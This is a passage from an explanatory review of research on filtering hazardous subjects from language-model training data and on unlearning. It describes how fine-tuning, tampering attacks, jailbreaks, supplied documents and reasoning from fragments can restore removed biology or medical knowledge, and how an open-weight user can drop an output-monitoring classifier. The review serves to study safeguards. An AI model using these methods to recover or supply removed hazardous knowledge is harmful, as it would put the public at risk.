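Shilov and colleagues propose a method that still works when some of the unwanted text goes unlabelled. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, lets text labelled as belonging to that subject change only that part, and deletes the part after training. In a test with Spanish as the unwanted subject, most of what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish stories also ended up in the reserved part. When 144 million Spanish tokens went unlabelled, the finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million. In a separate experiment with Wikipedia, the method needed about 5 per cent more computation than ordinary training. The largest model tested had only 254 million parameters.

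A developer with a poor classifier can also lower its threshold and remove much more text. Rathi and Radford found that this brought their models closer to the goal of performing poorly on medicine and well on other subjects. It works because even a poor classifier removes a larger share of the medical text than of the rest, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. But at the sizes they tested, lowering the threshold reduced performance on all subjects.

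Filtering is also more effective when it starts early. When Rathi and Radford began filtering only after 40 per cent of training, the slowdown was about a tenth as large. A developer who filters only the late stages, where the best scientific text is often concentrated, can therefore expect much less benefit.

### Larger models

The slowdown grew with model size across the range that Rathi and Radford tested. The filtered models' loss on medical text still fell as they grew, but more slowly than that of the unfiltered models. A developer worried about a particular dangerous ability cares about its absolute level. If document filtering slowed a leading system by a factor of 30, the system would still know as much about the filtered subject as an unfiltered one trained with a thirtieth of the computation, and that could be a very capable model.

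Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that a filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. They recommend testing models with more than seven billion parameters.

Shilov and colleagues are more pessimistic, citing research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful documents in a corpus. The number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and corpora grew. If the same holds for hazardous documents that a filter misses, a larger corpus requires a more accurate classifier, because a fixed error rate lets more documents through. The analogy is imperfect because planted documents usually teach a simple response to a trigger, while a laboratory method involves many facts and steps.

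*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies quality filters rather than hazard filters. It reports that large models trained for long enough can extract useful information even from very noisy text, and that they benefited even from text developers normally consider poor. This is indirect evidence that the harmless pages a blocklist discards may be more useful to a large model than O'Brien and colleagues' small losses suggest.

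These results don't establish how filtering affects the largest models. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, so their results can't show a trend with scale, and the trend Rathi and Radford found covers models only up to 1.8 billion parameters.

### Neighbouring subjects

Models lose the most wanted knowledge in the subjects closest to the filtered one. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly harmed models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

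Shilov and colleagues examined this trade-off by training models on English Wikipedia filtered in two ways. One filter removed only articles classified as biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. The other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Models trained with the broader filter were worse at predicting biology, presumably because articles on the other three subjects contain a lot of it, but they also lost more knowledge of those subjects. Even the narrow filter slightly reduced knowledge of the three subjects, although it removed no articles classified under them.

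Both filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered one on history, geography and culture. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so a larger share of the filtered models' training covered these subjects. A filter can appear harmless on a broad test because gains like these can offset a loss in virology or medicine when scores are averaged. That loss may matter greatly to a doctor or vaccine researcher using the model.

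### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering has been less successful against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm with classifiers, one of them trained on 10,000 expert-labelled examples. To avoid losing historical and scientific information, they also had harmful passages rewritten with explanations of the dangers. Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built WMDP, studied training data with and without toxic text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both teams found that after the same safety training, models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data.

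O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They gave the models 250 harmful requests and used GPT-4o to grade whether the models complied and how useful the answers were. When the prompt included examples of compliance with other harmful requests, the filtered model was considerably more likely to comply than the unfiltered one.

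Both toxicity teams had suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it, which seems to conflict with the success of filtering biology. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this explanation applies to propensities, such as rudeness or a readiness to comply, but not to knowledge. A model can be rude using words that appear in every kind of text, so it can still be rude after the rudest pages are deleted. But it can't state the melting point of an obscure alloy unless its training data included the figure or enough information to work it out. Such precise facts come from a small part of the corpus, which a filter can remove.

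The distinction is plausible, but the evidence for it compares different models, corpora and tests. A better test would filter the same corpus once for toxicity and once for a scientific subject, then train otherwise identical models on the two versions. Some abilities also fall between the two categories. For example, writing a convincing fraudulent email takes little specialised knowledge, but it requires skill as well as willingness.

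Rathi and Radford's refusal experiments support the distinction in part. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with almost no increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The researchers think unfamiliar words were enough to trigger its refusals, a cue that toxic text doesn't provide because its words also appear elsewhere in the training data. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, so removing whole documents may make later safety training harder even when the target is knowledge.

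## Whether models can assemble removed facts from fragments

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still scored above chance on the robust WMDP-Bio questions. Test-taking skill and documents that the filter missed may explain much of this, but a model can also learn a fact after a filter has removed every document on the subject. Suppose a developer deletes all the pages about a particular rye loaf, so that the model will not learn that it bakes at 230 degrees. The model could still get the temperature in three ways:

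- A history of the baker's home town mentions it in passing.
- A page about ovens says that the loaf bakes at the same temperature as a certain wheat loaf, and a page about the wheat loaf gives the figure.
- The model knows enough about dough and heat to work out a suitable temperature.

A more accurate document classifier would do little about any of these, because the pages involved really are about something else.

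### Short passages in harmless documents

GPT-2 learned some French from stray phrases in English text. Rathi and Radford quote a sentence in which an English speaker denies being the cleverest man in the world and adds, "Je ne suis pas un imbecile." A filter that classifies whole pages would rightly label that page English. To remove the French, a developer would have to delete the page or cut out the phrase.

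Cutting out only the hazardous passage removes far less harmless text than deleting the whole document. Suppose that 1 per cent of the documents in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus are harmless apart from one hazardous passage of 30 tokens. Keeping these documents whole would leave about 123 million hazardous tokens in the corpus, while deleting them would remove 4.9 billion tokens, 97.5 per cent of them harmless.

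Research on influence functions also supports filtering parts of documents rather than whole documents. An influence function estimates how a model's parameters, and therefore its output, would change if a given piece of text were added to the training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. According to Rathi and Radford, it found that the estimated effect of individual tokens varied substantially within a single document. If so, a single score for a document is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering tokens weakened models' medical knowledge far more than filtering documents did.

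A developer who filters tokens can leave a hazardous phrase in the training text but stop the model from learning to predict it. Rathi and Radford warn that the model may still form a useful internal representation of the phrase, because it can use the phrase to predict the harmless words that follow. Replacing the phrase with a blank marker prevents this but makes the surrounding text less coherent.

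Rathi and Radford also suggest removing text according to its estimated influence on an ability, which might catch passages that strengthen the ability without mentioning the subject. But the estimates may not be good enough. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily change its behaviour. The models that Rathi and Radford trained are therefore better evidence for token filtering than influence estimates are.

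GPT-2 could learn some French from thousands of unrelated phrases because each one gave it practice in the same vocabulary and grammar. The baking temperature in the town history has no such support from other pages, so GPT-2's French doesn't show that a model can learn a fact from one stray sentence. Grosse and colleagues also found that a passage's estimated influence fell to almost nothing when the order of its key phrases was reversed. A sentence that gives the loaf and then the temperature may therefore do little to help a model identify the loaf from the temperature.

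### Facts implied by many documents together

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, asked whether a model could recover censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training data. They studied the question with harmless puzzles, the best known of which hides the identity of a city:

1. The researchers chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a meaningless name such as "City 50337".
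2. They wrote 25,225 training examples, about 5,000 for each hidden city. Each example gave the distance or direction between a hidden city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away, with some error added to the distances.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on all the examples once.
4. They asked the model what City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the model could not write out any reasoning.

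No single example reveals the answer. One puts City 50337 about 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, which is true of every point on a circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city narrows this to two points at most, and a third distance usually settles which is right. Because the distances include added error, a model needs more than three examples to be confident.

Ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. They also gave the right local food an average probability of 57 per cent when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, although no training example mentioned food. GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably worked out the cities during training, not when answering.

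Another puzzle required the models to combine even more examples. The researchers trained models on the results of individual flips of coins that landed heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could identify the right coin from the probabilities given by 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

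The models did poorly on harder versions. They could write out the definition of a simple function, such as adding 14, after seeing only its inputs and outputs, but they struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. In one puzzle, the model had to identify two unnamed functions from data that both had produced. It beat its baseline but still did poorly. GPT-3.5 also made larger errors on distances under 2,000 kilometres, which its training data had not included. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four puzzles that both models attempted.

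The city task is easier than recovering a deleted fact because the model had already learned about Paris, including its location and food. The training may have done little more than connect a new label to this existing concept. A model trained on a filtered corpus may have no such concept to connect.

The evidence was also unusually concentrated. Each hidden city had about 5,000 examples that all used the same label for it, and the training set contained no unrelated text. In ordinary training data, clues to a deleted fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences and might each use a different name for its subject. The task with unnamed functions is closer to this, and the models did badly on it. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety. But they noted that the variety of ordinary training data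 might make these inferences easier as well as harder.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples of behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to make choices that fitted a pattern, such as always taking the risky option, and could sometimes report the pattern when asked.

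### Combining two separately learned facts

Researchers have more closely studied inferences that need only two facts, like the one that gives the rye loaf's temperature. They usually make the model answer without writing out any steps, to find out how much reasoning it can do where nobody can read it.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They put the two facts in separate documents and phrased each in 30 ways. For 450 such pairs, they also included a question that combined the facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. They tested the models with combined questions about 243 other pairs. The models recalled the individual facts almost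 perfectly, and most combined them well if they could reason in writing, but all four scored at chance when they had to answer immediately.

The result changed when the models acquired the facts differently. Llama 3 8B scored above chance when both facts were in the same training document or both were in the prompt. It also had some success when one fact came from its original training. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. It answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly. It could recall the real-world fact only about 65 per cent of the time, so it combined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it had both.

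Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a likely reason for the failures by training small models from scratch on symbolic facts. The models could use a fact as the second step of an inference only if a training example had already used it that way. Seeing the fact on its own was not enough. The lower layers correctly identified the intermediate answer (Hay, in the marriage example), but the upper layers had learned only to output such an answer, not to look up anything further about it. When the researchers changed the design so that the intermediate result passed through the same layers twice, the models did well on every type of question. Written reasoning probably helps for a similar reason, since the model reads "Hay" back as text and can start a new lookup.

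Stronger models combine facts more often, even without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on questions that chain real facts together, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | near chance |
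| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% | near chance |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% | near chance |

The scores for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler contains no information about the question, but it lets a model do more computation before it answers. It raised Gemini's two-step score from 46 to 60 per cent. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Greenblatt had to use a workaround to switch off that model's reasoning.

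Questions about real facts can overstate a model's ability to combine separate facts, because the model may have seen the first and last items of a chain together in its training data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, exclude questions where this might have happened. Greenblatt tried to avoid this problem by chaining largely unrelated facts.

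*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models combine facts from memory with how well they combine facts given in the prompt. It used chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and tested each model's memory only on chains whose individual facts the model knew. From memory, three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-step questions and at most 12 per cent of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three answered every two-step question correctly. A filtered model that knows the harmless fragments of a removed fact may therefore fail to combine them until a user or a search tool puts them in the prompt.

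These limits are not much of a safeguard, because a user can normally let a model reason in writing. But test questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" also help the model a great deal by specifying which two facts to combine and in what order. A person looking for a deleted fact usually doesn't know which harmless facts imply it, and two-step tests do not measure whether a model could find those facts.

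Tests on small models probably can't settle whether models can assemble removed facts from fragments. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with eight billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. No model reliably beat guessing when asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. O'Brien and colleagues' models are slightly smaller and had about half as much training text, so they may have been too weak to combine separate facts at all. If so, their low scores after filtering don't show that a stronger model would also fail to recover the missing knowledge.

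### Deriving what is missing from general knowledge

A model might work out a hazardous fact from general science even if its training corpus contained no clues to that fact. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that some dual-use abilities (those with both good and harmful uses) may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, and describes this as an open problem.

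Most of the skills involved in doing something dangerous are ordinary, such as reading papers, planning experiments and working out why one failed. A developer can't remove the text that teaches these skills without ruining the model for legitimate science. A capable model trained on that text may be able to infer the specialised details that were removed.

But many details cannot be worked out, which follows from O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and propensities. A model cannot deduce where Hay was born from an understanding of marriage or geography. Technical work also depends on details that people found by trial and error, and a model without them has to guess or repeat the trials.

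Some indirect evidence suggests that these particulars come from few documents. Grosse and colleagues found that a small share of the training text accounted for much of the estimated influence on an output. They did not study hazardous facts, and Li and Zhao's team later questioned the method. Grosse and colleagues also found that the patterns of influence became more abstract in larger models. This favours the entanglement argument because it suggests that larger models learn more from text that is related in meaning but worded differently.

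Anthropic's article offers more direct evidence that a developer can separate specialised knowledge. Researchers from Anthropic and the company AE Studio used a method similar to the one in *Beyond Data Filtering*, but with a separate removable group of neurons for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a group removed knowledge of its subject roughly as well as filtering out the text would have, without reducing general performance. This held for seven model sizes between 50 million and five billion parameters.

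However, the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. The ability to predict text about a subject is easier to separate out than the ability to do work in that subject. A model without its virology neurons may predict a virology paper poorly but still be able to work out some of its contents by reasoning, particularly if it can write at length.

The reply about precise details also assumes that a person needs the exact detail that the filter removed. Someone baking the rye loaf doesn't need to know that the original recipe says 230 degrees if 220 works nearly as well. When many values or methods would work, a model only has to find one of them. But if a task depends on ten missing details that must all be exact, and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it gets all ten right 11 per cent of the time. If it gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it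 gets all ten right 60 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody learns from failed attempts, but it shows how a modest improvement in general skill could undo much of a filter's benefit.

Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still be useful against such a model. To derive the missing knowledge, the model would have to reason about the subject at length in writing, which would give a classifier monitoring its output much more text in which to spot the problem. This works when a company runs the model on its own computers, but a person who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave the classifier out.

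### Testing reassembly directly

No published study appears to have filtered a corpus for hazardous content and then tested whether the model could reassemble what was missing. Treutlein and colleagues raised the question without testing it. A direct test could use invented facts, each of which follows from several clues in separate documents. Researchers would add these documents to an ordinary corpus and train three otherwise identical models:

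| Training corpus | Documents stating the fact | Clues | What correct answers would indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Included | All | The model can learn and recall the fact |
| Filtered | Removed | All | Reassembly, guessing or a leak |
| Filtered, with a gap | Removed | One essential clue missing | Guessing or a leak |

The difference between the two filtered models would measure reassembly. The researchers could then vary the number of clues, the amount of unrelated text around them and whether any two clues share a document. Sharing a document made a large difference in Balesni and colleagues' experiments. The researchers should test the models with and without written reasoning. They should also ask some questions without naming the facts to combine, because a real user may not know them.

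The main difficulty is choosing the size of the models. Training large models from scratch three times is expensive, while small ones may fail because they cannot combine facts at all. Researchers could instead fine-tune an existing large model on the documents, but Balesni and colleagues found that models were worse at combining facts when both came from fine-tuning. A negative result might then be due to the fine-tuning.

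To test a real hazard filter, researchers could take the questions that a filtered model still answers correctly, look for remaining documents that jointly imply the answers, delete those documents and retrain the model. Liu and colleagues did something similar with passages that their models could recite. If the retrained model scored lower on those questions than on a matched set, that would suggest that the model had been using the deleted documents. The list of documents would be dangerous to publish because it would show exactly which harmless sources to combine, but researchers could avoid that problem by using a stand-in subject such as medicine.

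## How much fine-tuning restores knowledge after filtering or unlearning

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train a missing fact back in rather than rely on the model to infer it. A developer can only try to increase the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the model's knowledge to the level of an unfiltered one.

Unlearning, the main alternative to filtering, costs the developer far less because it needs no new training run. In the studies that compare the two directly, restoring the knowledge took 1.5 to more than 10 times as much fine-tuning in filtered models as in unlearned ones.

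### How RMU and circuit breaking work

Each layer of a language model turns every token in a text into a list of numbers, called a representation, which later layers use to predict the next token. The unlearning methods that researchers most often compare with filtering work by disrupting the representations of hazardous text.

One of these, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), comes from the same paper by Li and colleagues as the WMDP benchmark. The developer picks a random list of numbers and fine-tunes the model on two kinds of text. On hazardous text, training pushes the representations toward the random list. On ordinary text, it keeps them close to those of the original model. Training minimises the sum

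‖h(f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

where f is hazardous text, r is ordinary text, h is the representation in the model being changed, h₀ is the representation in the original model, and c·u is the random list u multiplied by a fixed number c. A larger α protects ordinary knowledge better but weakens the unlearning.

If the unwanted subject were bread, the word "sourdough" would produce noise in the middle layers of the network, and later layers could not use that noise to answer a question about how long dough should rise. But the model might still have most of the parameters that stored the answer.

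Circuit breaking also leaves ordinary representations alone, but it turns hazardous ones until they are at right angles to the originals, rather than pushing them toward a random target. Later layers can then no longer use the information in the usual way. O'Brien and colleagues did this at six layers with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a network while its original parameters stay fixed. They also tested a version with latent adversarial training, which searches for changes to the representations that would bring the unwanted knowledge back out and trains the model to withhold it despite those changes.

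Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. Those results alone would give a developer little reason to pay for the new training run that filtering requires.

### How quickly fine-tuning undoes unlearning

The broadest comparison of unlearning methods is by Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight methods to Llama 3 8B to remove the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests, then tried to restore it with eleven attacks. Five of the attacks change only the prompt, and the other six change the model's parameters or representations.

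The researchers ranked the methods by an unlearning score. They subtracted the drop in general ability from the drop in the WMDP-Bio score, then divided the result by how far the original model's WMDP-Bio score was above chance. A perfect method scores 1. Circuit breaking, called representation rerouting in the paper, lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 70 to 26 per cent and general ability by one point. Its score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96, the highest of the eight. RMU scored 0.84.

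These are the WMDP-Bio results for the best version of four methods, with a separate score for conversation:

| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
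| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breaking resisted prompt attacks well, but the best attack on the model itself restored 40 of the 44 points that circuit breaking had removed. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Only tamper attack resistance, a method designed to withstand fine-tuning, withstood these attacks, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had difficulty producing fluent text.

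Fine-tuning also worked at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues tested. A company that keeps its weights private could therefore use fine-tuning to cautiously estimate what knowledge future jailbreaks might recover.

### Hidden and removed knowledge

A model can hardly learn a field of biology from 128 examples, so most of the recovered knowledge was probably still in the parameters. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests this more directly, starting from a strict definition of removal. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the parameters after unlearning would be predictably different had it been founded in 1949, they still contain information about the date, even if the model never outputs it.

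Nobody can rerun history to check, so the researchers used sets of facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years in which various events of the twentieth century took place. Their test had four steps:

1. Divide the facts into five groups of 157.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four of the groups.
4. Test it on the fifth.

Learning the dates of 628 events in four groups does not teach a model the dates of the events in a fifth. If fine-tuning on the four groups restores the model's accuracy on the fifth, the unlearning must have hidden the fifth group's dates rather than removed them.

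Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other unlearning methods on historical dates, general exam questions and WMDP questions. After fine-tuning, the unlearned models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy of the original model given the same fine-tuning. On the historical dates, they also strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25 per cent, but fine-tuning still brought back most of the dates.

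To check that the facts were independent, the researchers invented people with random birth years and trained a model on four groups of birthdays it had never seen. It scored at most 31 per cent on the fifth group, not far above guessing.

One experiment with the invented birthdays was an exception. The researchers taught a model all of them by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. The test recovered less than 35 per cent of the original accuracy for two of the three methods, though much more for RMU. Facts from a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to erase than facts from pretraining. If so, unlearning methods tested only on freshly taught facts will look more durable than they are.

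The test can detect remaining knowledge, but a negative result does not prove that the knowledge is gone. A method might hide each fact separately, so that fine-tuning on some facts would not uncover the others.

A well-filtered model should contain little of the hazardous knowledge, so fine-tuning has to teach the missing material. This should take much more text than restoring knowledge that remains in a model after unlearning.

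### Ten thousand steps on a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their filtered models on the papers they had used to build the filter. These papers are nearly ideal material for an attacker and include sources for the WMDP-Bio questions. Two passes through the collection came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. The researchers attacked each model four times, twice by adjusting all the parameters and twice by training only adapters.

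The filtered models resisted the attack throughout, and they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models protected by circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used more examples and more steps than any in the ten earlier papers they compared it with.

The test ended at 305 million tokens, so that figure doesn't show how much fine-tuning full recovery would take. The researchers also say that better attacks than theirs probably exist. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models did worse than the circuit-breaking models against one attack the researchers tried, which alters representations instead of parameters.

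They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles for the same number of steps. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so a company using a model protected by circuit breaking could restore the hazardous knowledge by accident. An attacker could restore it without any hazardous text.

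In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to changes in its representations and to prompts containing sample questions with answers. Circuit breaking may also have made the model slightly more resistant to fine-tuning.

### Much lower costs in other studies

Shilov and colleagues also found that filtering withstands more fine-tuning than unlearning does, but their totals were very different. They measured how much biology text it took before their Wikipedia models again predicted biology articles as well as an unfiltered model. It took 13 million tokens after RMU, 85 million after their narrow filter, and 92 million after their broader filter, which also removed neighbouring subjects.

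In Rathi and Radford's experiments, restoring the largest model's ability to predict medical papers took only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens after document filtering as after RMU, an unlearning method. Replacing medical tokens with a blank marker raised the number to 13 times as many as after RMU. The gap between RMU and filtering widened as the models grew.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also removed medical knowledge and tested models on medical papers, reports the smallest amounts of fine-tuning needed to restore it. Its largest model, with about one billion parameters, matched an unfiltered model after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, about 1/3,000 of the text that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood.

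| Study | Parameters | Pretraining text | Test of recovery | Fine-tuning text for the filtered model | As a share of pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion tokens | Biology questions | Still resistant at 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 3.7 billion tokens | Predicting biology articles | 85 to 92 million tokens | 2.3% to 2.5% |
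| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | About 21 billion tokens | Predicting medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |

The studies used different tests, subjects, filters and models, so their results do not contradict each other. The tests probably account for most of the gap. The papers in O'Brien and colleagues' collection average about 6,200 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers. From those, a model could learn a good deal about how medical papers are written, including their usual structure, abbreviations and stock phrases, but no model could learn medicine from them, especially after a filter had removed about four billion tokens of mostly medical text from its training data.

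The unfiltered model used as the target had learned medicine from educational web pages, few of which read like research papers. It therefore probably predicted research papers poorly, and the filtered model could match it by learning their style without learning much medicine. Neither Glarou and Jaggi nor Rathi and Radford test this explanation, but the other results fit it.

In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of Wikipedia articles used for fine-tuning and testing, so fine-tuning could not close the gap just by teaching the articles' style. Relearning took a lot of text. The corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the model trained with the broader filter needed about two thirds as much biology text as the filter had removed.

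In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered virology and three other subjects from the training data. They trained every model on general scientific papers in the same format, so that fine-tuning would not improve results just by teaching the format. They then fine-tuned each filtered model on about 0.5 million tokens of a missing subject, five times as much as Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed. Fine-tuning closed less of the gap left by filtering as model size increased.

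The amount of fine-tuning needed also depends on the subject. A model trained without the most heavily medical documents still learns medicine from the rest, so it has less to relearn. The topics in WMDP-Bio are much rarer, and O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed far more text than there is on those topics.

The question-based test is the better guide to the risk of misuse, because someone trying to cause harm needs facts rather than a good imitation of a scientific paper. But answering questions about a subject is much easier than doing practical work in it, and none of these studies measures how much fine-tuning would restore the ability to do that work.

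Comparing methods within one study is more reliable than comparing token totals across studies, but the results still vary. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as circuit breaking. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, it withstood about seven times as much as RMU. In Rathi and Radford's tests, removing whole documents was only 1.5 times as durable as RMU. If fine-tuning on medical papers mostly teaches style, the last figure may understate the advantage of filtering, because both models have the same style to learn.

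### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering removes text about a subject, but the model can still learn about the subject from the text that remains. Glarou and Jaggi therefore also used some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20 per cent of the corpus's tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's parameters to make the text less predictable to it.

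The table shows how many tokens of medical papers, in millions, each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. The researchers applied RMU to the filtered model, not to an unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
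| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression increased the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge threefold in the smallest model and twentyfold in the largest. The largest model's predictions of ordinary text were almost unchanged. It became worse at biology, but by less than the models with RMU or token filtering. The largest model used a weaker suppression setting, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others.

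The models' scores before fine-tuning did not reliably predict how easily fine-tuning would restore the knowledge. In the two largest sizes, RMU made models worse at medical questions than suppression did, yet fine-tuning reversed RMU with a tenth or less of the text it needed to reverse suppression. In a side experiment, Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share the running averages that the training algorithm uses to smooth its adjustments. The model then appeared to have far less medical knowledge, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. A developer who tunes a safeguard for the lowest possible score on a hazard test may therefore choose one that is easy to undo.

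Suppression also makes classifier errors more harmful. If a filter wrongly removes a harmless page, the model just doesn't learn from it, but if the page also goes into the suppression set, the model is trained against its contents. Dangerous documents that the classifier misses stay in the ordinary training data, and suppression can counteract them only if its effect extends beyond the documents in the suppression set.

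The gain is large in relative terms, but even the most resistant model caught up on medical papers after fine-tuning on text equal to only about 0.01 per cent of its pretraining data. There is some evidence that medical knowledge took longer to return. After fine-tuning well beyond that point, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone, though it no longer did worse than the model with token filtering.

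### Information supplied in the prompt

Fine-tuning may be unnecessary if a user can supply the missing information in the prompt or through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested how well models use such information with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers on the proxy topics, and told it to make each one hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The models answered the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt.

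When given the abstract, the filtered models did well. They lacked knowledge of the subject but could still find the answer in a scientific text. Models with circuit breaking, filtered or not, often failed even though the abstract contained the answer, because the method disrupts how a model processes any text on the subject. This is the clearest case of an unlearning method doing something filtering cannot, which is to hinder a model from using information supplied in the prompt.

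But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, every safeguard failed, alone and in combination. For an open-weight model, circuit breaking therefore mainly protects against people who cannot or will not fine-tune it.

This test probably overstates how much a filtered model would help an attacker, because each question came with the passage needed to answer it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could often find the same information without the model. A model is more useful to someone who has many relevant papers but cannot understand them or combine them into a plan, and questions about single abstracts do not test that.

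A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from this property. It could train one filtered model for everyone and give vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database of the missing material. The model could use that material to answer those users but could provide little information on the subject to anyone else.

### The cost of computation and the cost of data

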